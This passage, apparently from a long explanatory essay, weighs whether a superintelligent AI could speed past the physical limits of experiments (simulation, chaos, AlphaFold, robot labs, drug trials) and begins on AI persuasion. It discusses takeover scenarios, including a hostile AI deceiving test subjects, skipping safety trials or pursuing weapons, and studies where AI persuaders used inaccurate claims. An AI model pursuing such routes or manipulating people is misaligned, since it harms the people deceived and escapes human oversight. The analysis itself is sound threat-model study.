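It is also unclear how much of the finding Claude produced independently. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently finished his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said his unpublished research described "essentially the same finding" and that he had used Claude extensively while working on it. His group says it had studied the system for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports his account and Anthropic's denial. Buckmaster had raised a similar question about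 the Navier–Stokes proof, because he and Alpöge had kept drafts of related work in OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI first said it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models, but later said an internal investigation had found no possible influence.

The origin of a proof matters a great deal for judging what an AI can infer from public data, even though it doesn't affect whether the proof is correct. Claude may have found the enzyme system independently, in DNA databases where very few people had noticed it, or it may have drawn on Mestre's work, in which case a human had already noticed it. A fairer test would be to train a model only on material from before a certain date, then ask it for discoveries that people later made from the same material. The testers would have to count its wrong answers as well as its right ones, since a system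 that makes enough guesses will sometimes be right by luck.

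## Whether simulation can replace physical experiments

Physicists know the laws that govern atoms under ordinary conditions well enough for nearly all of chemistry and biology. With enough computing power, an AI could in principle calculate the result of an experiment instead of running it. This would remove most of the waiting that Kelly's argument depends on. It would also partly answer the objection to takeover stories, because an AI that tested its designs on a computer would not need a laboratory or helpers until it was ready to build.

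*Think Twice* describes how this might work. An AI first simulates a system atom by atom. It looks for regularities in the results and turns them into perhaps several thousand "rules of thumb", which predict what the system will do without following every atom. It can then simulate larger systems with less computation and much faster than they run in reality. Anissimov compares this to bridge design, which engineers now do by routine calculation from known laws. He accepts that someone must check the models against physical tests, but he thinks the AI can use each part of a model freely once it has passed.

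Part of this argument is circular. Anissimov's large simulations run on "futuristic nanocomputers" that superintelligent AIs have already built, but an AI that needs simulation to invent nanotechnology would not yet have those computers.

Kelly had already objected on The Technium that the "testing, vetting and proving" of models takes calendar time. So he and Anissimov agree that models need tests but disagree about how many. Anissimov expects detailed simulations to be very cheap to run on the nanocomputers he envisions, though he gives no calculation.

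### What the calculations cost

Schrödinger's equation describes how electrons behave in matter. Solving it directly takes an enormous amount of computation because every electron repels every other, so a computer cannot treat them one at a time. If the computer divides space into ten points along each of its three dimensions, one electron has 10³ possible positions. *N* electrons have 10³ᴺ combinations of positions, and the computer must store a number for each, so every additional electron requires a thousand times as much memory. A tiny piece of salt crystal with 28 electrons needs 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

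Chemists therefore use approximations. The most popular, density functional theory, works with the overall density of electrons at each point and estimates how they affect one another. In its simplest version, the computing time grows roughly with the cube of the number of electrons. A more accurate method, called GW, grows roughly with the fourth power. If the simple method takes a minute for 100 electrons and GW takes a hundred times as long, the times for larger systems are:

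| Electrons | Simple method | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

Even the slower method, GW, makes mistakes. The band gap of a material is a range of energies that its electrons cannot have, and it determines, among other things, the colour of an LED. The simple method often gets it wrong by a factor of two or more. In one comparison, GW was off by 8 per cent for diamond and 11 per cent for zinc oxide. Chemists learned the size of these errors by measuring real crystals, as Kelly would expect. A superintelligence might well find better approximations, but it would still need a way to learn how far to trust them on a new kind of material. It would also need to know which impurities a particular sample contained, which it could not work out from equations alone.

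Many projects don't require great accuracy, though. A chemist who wants one useful material out of a thousand can use a rough calculation to discard 900 of them and a more accurate one to discard most of the rest, then make the last few. This could cut the number of experiments a hundredfold without eliminating them.

For large molecules such as proteins, researchers usually use molecular dynamics, which leaves out the electrons and calculates the forces between whole atoms. Atoms vibrate so quickly that each step of the simulation can cover only about two femtoseconds, or two millionths of a billionth of a second. Simulating one millisecond, which is long enough for some proteins to fold but too short for many others, therefore takes about 500 billion steps. The computer must run these steps in order because each one starts from the result of the one before.

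*The Dynamics of a Highly Curved Membrane Revealed by All-atom Molecular Dynamics* (2022) gives a simulation speed of 20 nanoseconds a day for its system on eight graphics cards. At that rate, a millisecond would take 137 years. Anton 3, a supercomputer built for molecular dynamics, can simulate up to 250 microseconds a day for about 100,000 atoms, according to *Latent Representation and Simulation of Markov Processes via Time-Lagged Information Bottleneck* (2023). At that speed, a millisecond would take four days, which is still about 350 million times slower than the molecules themselves. At this level of detail, simulations lag behind real molecules, whereas Kelly worried about having to wait for real cells to catch up with their simulations.

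Faster computers will narrow the gap between simulated and natural speed. *Molecular Dynamics* (2023) lists a simulation of 20 picoseconds in 1977 and one of a millisecond in 2010, a 50-million-fold increase in 33 years. It projects that computers will not simulate the folding of even one protein at natural speed until about 2080.

Anissimov's rules of thumb offer a way to avoid the wait, and a small version of his idea already works. The work on the information bottleneck trained a program on detailed simulations of two very small proteins, then used it to produce new simulations. The program took about an hour to produce one that would have taken about three months on a single graphics card. But it needed several detailed simulations to learn from, and its results only approximate theirs. If the original formulas for the forces between atoms were wrong, the program's results would be wrong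 too.

### Chaos and control

In some systems, the main obstacle is measuring the starting conditions. A system is chaotic if small errors in its starting conditions grow exponentially. If the first error is *e*₀ and it grows at rate *λ*, then after time *t* it is *e*₀ × exp(*λt*). A forecast is useful until the error reaches some tolerable size *E*, which happens at:

*t* = (1/*λ*) × ln(*E*/*e*₀)

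Each additional digit of measurement precision extends the forecast by the same amount of time, (ln 10)/*λ*.

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) calculates that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. After 12 bounces, an initial error the width of an atom has grown by a factor of about 240 million and is as large as a disk. Measuring the starting position ten times more precisely would extend the forecast by less than one and a half bounces.

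The weather is chaotic too. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) write that after about ten days, detailed weather simulations do worse than a guess from historical averages. Better measurements would help up to a point. Hakim (2025) cites experiments in which removing up to 90 per cent of the initial error moved the limit to about 17 days, five days beyond that of a leading current model. Further precision would probably gain much less, because the smallest errors grow fastest. In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig write that tiny disturbances grow quickly in storm clouds and affect the weather of the whole planet after about two weeks.

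Chaos rules out some AI takeover stories. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes one in which a confined AI says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice in their next conversation, starting a chain of events that nobody could follow and that ends in nanofactories. No intelligence could plan such a chain, because a chaotic process somewhere along it would make the outcome unpredictable. AI Impacts adds that few people's worries about AI depend on a story like this.

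Chaos is a weaker objection to plans that can be corrected along the way. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* points out that professional players catch the ball and send it up ramps where its path is predictable, so they score highly without predicting a dozen bounces. High-speed control systems also hold together the turbulent plasma in fusion experiments. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* adds that the argument from chaos would apply equally to humans, who still make plans that work. It argues that critics would have to show that people have already found nearly all the predictable patterns in the world, and nobody has shown this.

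These are good replies to the claim that chaos severely limits power. They give less support to the idea that simulation can replace experiments, because steering a chaotic process requires sensors and motors in the right place at the right time. An AI would have to obtain that equipment first.

### AlphaFold

In the scenario Kelly mocked, an AI "cracks" protein folding in a few hours and has a nanotechnology device two days later. The first part has largely come true, though not by simulating the folding process, the method many people expected. Such simulation looked hopeless for most proteins. *Gauge field, strings, solitons, anomalies and the speed of life* (2014) said that, judging by the speed of these simulations, the problem seemed "doomed to endure" for a long time.

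In CASP, a contest held every two years, entrants are given the amino-acid sequences of proteins and predict their shapes, which laboratories have measured but not yet published. In November 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 achieved a median score of 92.4 out of 100. The organisers considered a score of about 90 comparable to a laboratory measurement. AlphaFold 2 predicts the final shape without simulating the folding. It learned from about 170,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive to which laboratories had contributed since 1971, and from the sequences of related proteins.

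Yudkowsky can fairly count AlphaFold 2 as a success for his view. In *AGI Ruin*, he recalls critics who asked how even a superintelligence could solve protein folding without planet-sized computers, and says this objection has become less common since AlphaFold 2. The critics had assumed that predicting the result of a process takes as much computation as simulating it. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 in a few weeks, and by 2022 had released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, over a thousand times as many as laboratories had measured in half a century. AlphaFold was far from superintelligent, so a superintelligence might find similar shortcuts to other problems that look hopeless.

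Kelly can reply that AlphaFold learned from an archive of protein structures measured in laboratories. At a commonly used estimate of $100,000 per structure, repeating the measurements would cost about $17 billion. An equally capable program in 1971 would have had almost no data to learn from. CASP's organisers could check AlphaFold's predictions quickly only because laboratories had already done the experiments. The data were free to DeepMind, as they would be to any AI with internet access, but most problems in biology have no archive of comparable size and quality.

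The second half of the scenario has not happened. Six years after AlphaFold 2, nobody has made a protein device that builds advanced nanotechnology. To design one, an engineer has to know a protein's shape, and also how it moves, what it sticks to and how it behaves among thousands of others. *Protein Dynamics Beyond Structure Prediction* (2026) explains that predicting how proteins fold over time is a fundamentally different problem from predicting their final shape, and that long simulations still require a lot of computation.

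AlphaFold has greatly reduced the trial and error in protein design. BindCraft, a program that relies on it, designs proteins to attach to a chosen target. In results published in 2025, between 10 and 100 per cent of its designs worked in the laboratory, depending on the target, whereas earlier methods often required thousands of attempts. But a device with many parts would be much harder to get right. Suppose it has twenty parts, each with an even chance of working. An AI would need about forty attempts if it could test the parts separately, but about a million (2²⁰) if it could test only the finished device. Anissimov's argument is therefore most convincing for machines whose parts someone can test one by one, and even that requires ordering the parts from a laboratory and checking the results.

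### Weather, materials and cells

Weather forecasting has since become the clearest success for simulators that learn from data. DeepMind's GraphCast, published in 2023, makes a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one machine. It beat the main physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on about 90 per cent of the measures DeepMind tested. The centre put its own AI model into regular service in February 2025. Forecasters have an unusual advantage because they have decades of detailed records from around the world and can check every new forecast against the actual weather within days.

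But a model can forecast well and still be wrong about the process. Eos' *AI Meets Its Match* reports Selz and Craig's finding that AI weather models do not reproduce the butterfly effect, the growth of tiny disturbances into large ones. Using such a model to estimate how far ahead the weather is predictable could give too optimistic an answer. Learned models can also fail on events unlike those in their training data. In 2025, Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues removed all the strong tropical cyclones from one model's training data. The model then badly underestimated the strongest storms, though it did better when the data included strong storms from a different ocean. An AI designing a new technology would face this problem constantly, because it would have to predict the behavior of things that nobody has built or recorded.

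In materials science, computers have predicted far more materials than laboratories have tested. In 2023, DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had found 2.2 million new crystal structures, including about 380,000 that should be stable. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Thousands contained scarce radioactive elements, for example. GNoME was trained mainly on density functional calculations, so its predictions of stability could be no more reliable than those calculations.

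MatterGen, a Microsoft system described in 2025, proposes materials with a desired property. Researchers made one of them, a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen, and found that its resistance to compression was within 20 per cent of the target. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt argued that the compound had been known since 1972 and was in MatterGen's training data. If he is right, the experiment shows that MatterGen can pick a suitable material but is poor evidence that it can invent one.

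Cells are harder still to simulate. AI Impacts noted in 2023 that nobody had made a simulation that behaved like the roundworm *C. elegans*, although biologists had known the connections between its 302 neurons since 1986. It attributed this partly to a lack of funding. "Virtual cell" models instead learn from measurements of gene activity in millions of cells. One use for them is to predict what happens when a biologist alters particular genes. In 2025, Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders found that none of the seven deep-learning models they tested did this better than very simple formulas, such as one that predicts the effect of altering two genes together by adding the effects of altering each alone.

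The result is disputed. Researchers at the company Shift Bioscience replied that common scoring methods favour predictions close to the average, and that some deep-learning models beat uninformative baselines on better-calibrated scores. Even so, biologists are still far from being able to test a treatment for ageing on a computer. Ageing was therefore a good example for Kelly to choose, but he meant his argument to hold for any intelligence, and these are early models. They may improve as laboratories produce more data, which AlphaFold also depended on.

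### When the simulator is wrong

An AI that relied on simulation would also have to notice when its simulator was wrong. *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026), a study at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, tested this. The researchers gave AI agents a virtual plate of unknown material, the results of one heating experiment and a simulator of heat flow. Each agent could design four more experiments. It then had to estimate three properties of the plate, including how well it conducts heat, and give a range for each that it was 95 per cent sure contained the true value. The plate was itself a more detailed simulation, so the researchers knew the true values.

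In some tasks, the agent's simulator left out real physics. For instance, the plate might contain a glued joint or conduct heat better as it got warmer. In one example with a hidden joint, the simulator could match the measurements almost perfectly with a conductivity that was 12 per cent too low. On these tasks, GPT-6 Astra's ranges contained the true value 94 per cent of the time and Claude Fable 5.2's 99 per cent. The other seven models' ranges contained it between 20 and 62 per cent of the time at their default settings, although their stated confidence was 95 per cent.

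The better models succeeded largely by choosing better experiments. In one task, the true conductivity was 0.70 at room temperature but rose as the plate warmed. Claude Opus 5.5 heated the plate strongly every time and gave a range of 0.80 to 1.75. Astra also tried gentle heating, where the flawed simulator was nearly correct, and gave a range of 0.68 to 0.72. Across the tasks with missing physics, Astra's ranges were right 82 per cent of the time, even when it did not identify what was missing. Telling three of the weaker models to widen their ranges to allow for a faulty simulator made no difference.

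Opus also had the information it needed in that task. Extrapolating its own results to zero heating gave a conductivity of 0.71. At maximum effort, it wrote about twenty times as much per task, and its ranges were right 93 per cent of the time instead of 62. It still rarely tried gentle heating, and improved mainly by working out which of its existing measurements to trust, so more thought partly replaced better experiments. This did not work for every model, though. Qwen3.8, a smaller model, wrote almost as much as Opus did at maximum effort, but its ranges were right only 38 per cent of the time.

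## How far physical experiments can be sped up

An AI with excellent simulators would still have to run some experiments on real materials, cells or people, and its progress would depend on how quickly it could finish them. Kelly thought the speed of natural processes mostly determines how long experiments take. Anissimov replied in *Think Twice* that there are four ways to speed up experimentation: run each experiment more quickly, use less material, run many experiments at once, and choose more useful ones.

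### Anissimov's four ways

Anissimov's main example is a machine that screens possible drugs. It tests 1,536 chemicals at once without human help and works out how the response to each one changes with the dose. It transfers only 23 nanolitres of each, so the 1,536 portions total about 35 microlitres, less than a drop of water. He imagines warehouses of such machines running hundreds of millions of experiments at once. Running a hundred million at once would take about 65,000 machines.

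The machine saves time by running many tests at once. If cells take two days to respond to a drug, 1,536 tests run together still take two days, but running them one after another would take more than eight years. Running tests together works only if nobody needs the result of one to design the next.

Using less material sometimes makes the experiment itself faster. Anissimov suggests replacing weights dropped from the Leaning Tower of Pisa with a diamond grain the size of a cell, dropped inside a tiny vacuum chamber. A fall of one millimetre takes about 0.014 seconds, compared with 3.4 seconds from the top of the tower. In biology, better sensors might let a researcher learn from ten cells what used to take a million. That would save materials and preparation, but the processes inside the cells would still take as long.

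Anissimov proposes speeding up slow biological processes by using networks of chemicals that imitate what happens in a cell but run faster. Biologists already do something similar when they study ageing in roundworms, which live for about three weeks. In both cases, researchers still have to find out whether the results hold for humans.

The fourth way depends most on intelligence. Anissimov thinks a superior mind might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would need a thousand to discover. It might also choose an easier goal, such as repairing the damage of ageing faster than it builds up, without fully understanding the cell. A robot called Eve, reported in 2015, reduced the number of experiments in a small way. According to *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories*, it used statistics to choose which chemicals to test instead of trying them all, and identified an anticancer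 compound that might work against malaria.

Measuring an early sign of the outcome can save even more time. In the 1990s, doctors found that the amount of HIV in a patient's blood predicted who would develop AIDS. Trials of HIV drugs could then finish in months, because researchers no longer had to wait for patients to fall ill or die. But early signs can mislead. Doctors once gave heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting them to prevent deaths, until a large trial in the late 1980s found that two of the drugs more than doubled the death rate. Researchers can learn whether an early sign is reliable only by following some patients until the outcome is known.

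| Way | Delay it removes | Delay it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Faster experiments | slow handling and measurement, idle nights | the pace of growth, ageing and chronic disease |
| Less material | making or buying large samples | effects that appear only at full size or in a whole body |
| Many at once | waiting for a free machine | the length of each experiment, and tests that need earlier results |
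| Better choices | experiments that teach little | the final tests of the answer |

None of this helps much when a project has to begin by building a very large instrument. CERN's council approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, and the first beam went round it in 2008. A cleverer designer might need only a smaller machine.

### Automated laboratories

Laboratories that combine robots with AI now use all four ways. A well-known early one is the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) described in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*. Researchers gave it a list of compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable. Programs trained on published recipes chose which powders to mix and how hot to heat them. Robot arms mixed and heated the powders, ground up the product and measured it with X-rays,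 and other programs used the measurements to identify what the laboratory had made. If less than half of the product was the intended compound, the A-Lab tried another recipe.

It tried 353 recipes in 17 days, or about 21 a day, and made 36 of its 57 targets. It also recorded which pairs of substances reacted and what they formed, so it could skip recipes that would lead to the same result. This cut the number of recipes worth considering by up to 80 per cent for some targets. Of the 17 compounds it clearly failed to make, 11 involved reactions too slow for its standard four hours of heating. The researchers made two more by regrinding the samples by hand and heating them to higher temperatures.

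These figures are corrected ones. Chemistry World reports that the team originally claimed 41 new compounds from 58 targets. In January 2024, Leeman, Liu and colleagues concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They thought two thirds of its claimed successes were probably known compounds whose atoms were less ordered than the calculations assumed, and that automated analysis of the X-ray data was not yet reliable. The A-Lab's leader, Gerbrand Ceder, conceded that a human could do that analysis better, according to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*. In an *Author Correction*, his team explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction software, not necessarily to science. After checking the X-ray data by hand, they confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and called the other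 four inconclusive.

The robots did the experiments in under three weeks, but people took much longer to agree on what the robots had made. An automated laboratory that misinterprets its results can make mistakes faster than a human one. Whether the materials were new matters less here, since a material that an AI needed would be just as useful if someone else had made it first.

In 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a larger experiment, this time in biology. They used cell-free protein synthesis, in which the protein-making machinery from broken-up bacteria works in a liquid mixture, so nobody has to grow living cells for each test. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe the work in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. OpenAI's model GPT-5 designed mixtures to make a fluorescent protein as cheaply as possible, and Ginkgo's robots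 in Boston tested them. After each round, GPT-5 received the results and designed the next. The laboratory tested about 36,000 mixtures in six months, and the cost fell to $422 per gram, 40 per cent below the previous best of $698.

Each test usually took 20 hours, so running all 36,000 one at a time would have taken 82 years. The project instead ran them in parallel over six main rounds, and six waits of 20 hours add up to five days. Most of the six months therefore went on other things, such as preparing materials, handling hundreds of plates and improving the procedure. This supports Anissimov, because better organisation and more robots could remove much of that time.

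Ginkgo's staff still wrote the robots' instructions, prepared the ingredients and loaded and unloaded them. When early results varied too much, staff changed the solutions to make the robots' measurements more accurate. Halfway through, they also improved the DNA and the bacterial extract. The results improved sharply in the next round, but in that round GPT-5 also gained internet access, more detailed data and a paper describing the previous record. These changes make it impossible to say how much of the improvement came from the model's own ideas.

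The project also shows that equipment suited to robots can change the result. The robots tested most mixtures in plates with 384 tiny wells, where the cheapest recipe produced 0.29 grams of protein per litre. The same volume of the same mixture produced 3.04 grams per litre in small tubes, probably because their shape let more oxygen reach it. The record price comes from those tubes, which people handled by hand. When the researchers tried one of their best mixtures on twelve other proteins, it made six of them in amounts large enough to see with a standard test. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that laboratory work still involves practical details that need experienced operators.

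Experiments can follow one another much faster when the chemistry is quick. Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف* describes PoLARIS, an American system that makes light-emitting crystals in tiny flowing droplets. In work published in May 2026, it ran 120 experiments in 12 hours and used the results to adjust later recipes. Scientists chose the starting materials and the property they wanted to improve. At that rate, a hundred experiments run one after another take ten hours, far less than the months or years that Kelly had in mind.

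A newer system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, AutoDNA, can handle a longer chain of different tasks. Its AI agents search the literature, choose chemicals, write code for more than twenty kinds of instrument and revise the procedure as results come in. In a demonstration published in November 2026, AutoDNA stored digital data in DNA and read it back without error, using 11,382 machine operations. *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか* (中村, 2026) points out that people restocked the chemicals and maintained the machines. People had also prepared the laboratory for the system.

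Setting up the robots can be slow. At Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a scientist and an engineer may spend weeks turning one experiment into instructions for a robot, according to AZoM's *Open Source AutoLabs Tool Speeds Battery Science Innovation at PNNL*. The laboratory built an AI tool, AutoLabs, to write the instructions. R&D World's *PNNL's self-correcting AI AutoLabs still needs an expert in the loop* reports that the robot could fully carry out only two of five experiments in the tool's first tests, and that a person reviews the instructions before each run.

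An AI without its own laboratory could pay another laboratory to run its experiments. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had designed proteins to attach to 15 biological targets and had succeeded with 14. Two outside companies made and tested the proteins, according to TecnoAndroid's *Claude entra in laboratorio*. This is quite close to the first step in the Singularity Institute's protein story, though these proteins only had to attach to their targets, and the customer was Anthropic rather than an AI.

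### Drug trials and Eroom's law

Robots help much less when an experiment requires patients. Ruxandra Teslo, who writes about the regulation of medicine, makes this her main objection to the claim that AI will soon cure disease. In *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck*, Teslo (2026) says clinical trials now take about seven years and cost more than a billion dollars per drug. Trials also produce irreplaceable data on human patients, so even an AI meant to predict trial results would need more trials to learn from.

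Amdahl's law, applied to medicine, limits how much faster discovery can speed up drug development. If a drug took five years to discover and seven to test, an AI that discovered it instantly would shorten the whole process from twelve years to seven, making it only about 1.7 times faster.

The sum describes how long one drug takes, not how many drugs arrive. If an AI discovered a thousand promising drugs tomorrow and all of them entered trials together, they would also finish in seven years. But the trials would cost over a trillion dollars at Teslo's figure, and they would have to recruit from the same pool of patients. Choosing better drugs would be cheaper. About nine in ten drugs that enter trials never reach the market. If AI raised the success rate from one in ten to one in five, the same trials would produce twice as many medicines, though none would arrive sooner.

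Teslo also points to the drug industry, where the number of new drugs approved per dollar of research fell for decades while scientific tools became far more powerful. In 2012, Jack Scannell and his colleagues named this trend Eroom's law, which spells "Moore" backwards in reference to Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. They found that the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950.

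Eroom's law is a problem for Anissimov's argument, because drug companies adopted machines like the one he describes during this decline. In 2016, Scannell and Jim Bosley calculated that a small improvement in how well a laboratory test predicts what happens in patients can be worth more than running ten or even a hundred times as many tests. On their account, the industry had become very good at running experiments from which it learned too little. A superintelligence might choose better experiments, so Eroom's law is stronger evidence against relying on the number of experiments than against relying on intelligence. Other causes of the decline had little to do with either, such as stricter regulation and competition from effective older drugs. Teslo notes that the decline has eased in the past decade. Genetics has helped companies predict which drugs will work, and they have moved towards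 cancers and rare diseases, where the standard for approval is often lower.

Her most striking example is "baby KJ", an American infant with a rare and often fatal genetic disease. In 2025, doctors treated him with a gene-editing therapy designed for his mutation. Teslo says the scientists know all they need to help other children but cannot easily do so, because manufacturing costs too much, partly due to regulation. Still, the team designed, made and tested the therapy in about six months, and American regulators took about a week to approve its use for this one child. They could move quickly because he was in great danger and had few alternatives, which isn't true of a healthy person who wants to live longer.

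### How AI-designed drugs have done

If AI already picked much better drugs, more of them should succeed in trials. A 2024 review by Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs had passed the first phase, which mainly tests safety, well above the usual rate. In the second phase, the first serious test of whether a drug works, only four of ten succeeded, which is about normal. The numbers are small, but they suggest that AI had become better at designing safe molecules but not yet at predicting which ones would treat a disease.

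Insilico Medicine developed rentosertib, one of the more promising drugs, for a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico used AI both to choose the protein to target and to design the drug, and says this took about 18 months. The first volunteers received it in late 2021. In a trial of 71 patients published in 2025, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. The trial was too small and short to establish that the drug works, and testing it in people had already taken longer than finding it.

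BenevolentAI's eczema treatment did no better than a placebo in 2023. Recursion used AI to analyse images of cells and found a possible treatment for a disease of the brain's blood vessels, but dropped it in 2025 when longer observation did not confirm early signs of benefit. Takeda's psoriasis drug zasocitinib succeeded in two large late-stage trials in December 2025. Chemists had designed it with the help of physical simulation and machine learning, but it still had to be tested in patients to confirm that it worked.

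### A century of biology in a decade

Amodei is much more optimistic than Teslo. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) predicted that powerful AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten years.

Amodei argues that most progress in biology comes from a small number of discoveries that open up new fields, such as new ways to read or edit DNA. The same scientists often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters, not only money or luck. Biologists noticed the CRISPR repeats in bacterial DNA in the 1980s but took about 25 years to turn the system into a gene-editing tool. Amodei thinks that millions of AIs, each better than the best human biologists and able to direct experiments, could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. But a missing idea explains only part of the CRISPR delay, because biologists spent some of those years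 on experiments to find out what the repeats did.

He also expects trials to become shorter. Many are slow, he says, because the drugs barely work and it takes a lot of evidence to detect a small benefit. The number of patients a trial needs does fall roughly with the square of the effect size, so a drug with three times the benefit needs about a ninth as many patients. A smaller trial can finish recruiting sooner, and a large benefit may be clear before the planned end.

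Covid-19 vaccines show how fast physical experiments can be. Moderna designed its vaccine within two days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it that December. Thinking faster could have saved at most two days of those eleven months. The trial finished quickly because the virus was spreading so fast that many people in the placebo group soon fell ill, and because the vaccine was about 94 per cent effective, which made the benefit obvious. Governments had also paid for manufacturing before they knew the result. They could do the same for a treatment to prevent dementia, but healthy volunteers might take decades to develop the disease.

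Amodei's forecast therefore depends on faster trials as well as faster discovery. A drug that needs seven years of trials cannot reach patients within five, even if AI discovers it immediately. His prediction is more plausible for knowledge and for treatments with large, rapid effects than for ageing. His company, Anthropic, is cautious about the near future. Its head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, told Reuters that biology's final test will remain real laboratory work for some time, and that using AI to carry out that work is in its "very early innings". Anthropic is not currently running clinical trials.

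### Delay from nature and delay from rules

Only part of those seven years is physical delay, the time a body takes to respond to treatment or a disease takes to progress. Companies also spend time preparing documents, negotiating with hospitals, and waiting for ethics committees and regulators. Teslo wants governments to shorten these administrative delays. She cites China, where trials are faster, as evidence that the delays matter. Over half of the licensing deals made by large Western drug companies now involve Chinese biotechnology firms, up from none a decade ago. Cheaper staff and heavy investment probably contributed to this rise too.

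An AI that cared nothing for law or safety would not follow these rules. It could start tests without permission, deceive the people it tested and accept injuries that would end a legal trial. It might also want a weapon rather than a medicine, and then it would not have to worry about side effects. The seven years in Teslo's argument are therefore a good guide to when patients will get new medicines, but not to how long a hostile AI would need to develop something.

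James Fodor, a critic of Bostrom's takeover argument, answers that such an AI would still need its product to work. Regulators require drug trials, but the trials also show which drugs fail, and most do. An AI that skipped them would save time but wouldn't learn which of its products failed. If it ran them illegally, it would avoid the paperwork but would have to hide the work, which would make it harder to buy equipment, hire staff or test anything on a large scale.

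The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, and it ignored the law. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax bacteria over part of Tokyo, and nobody is known to have fallen ill. Two years later it released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground and killed 13 people, far fewer than it had intended. These failures had little to do with waiting for regulators, though a superintelligence would presumably make fewer mistakes.

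## Persuading, hiring and directing people as a route to power

Governments, companies and private individuals already own the laboratories, factories and money that an AI would lack. An AI that could get enough of them to do what it wanted would not have to buy or build anything first. Experiments in their laboratories would still take just as long, but the AI could also gain control of things that people have already tested, including working weapons.

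An AI could persuade people to share its goals, or pay them to work for it whether or not they shared those goals. It could also give them instructions, which people often follow because they trust an adviser or are used to obeying whoever is in charge. But people it has persuaded may change their minds again, paid workers may sell its secrets, and people willing to follow its instructions may lack the skill to carry them out. Researchers have studied persuasion far more than hiring or instruction.

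### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, which included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

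The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After they lost, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

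| Human persuaders | Number | Change in opinion compared with control group (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI won mainly by writing more. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers restricted the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. Persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. These results do not suggest that the AI found arguments no human could think of. Its advantage might shrink in speech, because a listener cannot take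 in words much faster than a person can say them.

Most of the effect had faded when the researchers questioned many of the participants again in September 2026, a median of ten months after the conversations. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. To keep its supporters, an AI would probably have to keep talking to them. That would take few resources, but nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would maintain the effect.

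### Voters

Two large studies of political persuasion appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in December 2025. The *Science* paper, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 models on 707 political issues and collected nearly 77,000 responses from British adults. A month after people talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the original change in their opinions remained.

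The researchers estimated that an AI with all the most persuasive settings would move opinions by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 points among people who disagreed at the start. Accuracy fell as persuasion rose, and with those settings almost 30 per cent of the AI's claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average. But the falsehoods may have been a side effect of making so many claims, because instructing one model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive.

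Hackenburg and colleagues also found that using ten times as much computing to train a model made it about 1.6 points more persuasive. If that trend continued, a million times as much would add less than ten points. Training a model differently could matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points. A superintelligence might also differ from these models in ways that the amount of computing does not capture. Still, the trend does not suggest that an AI will soon become irresistible.

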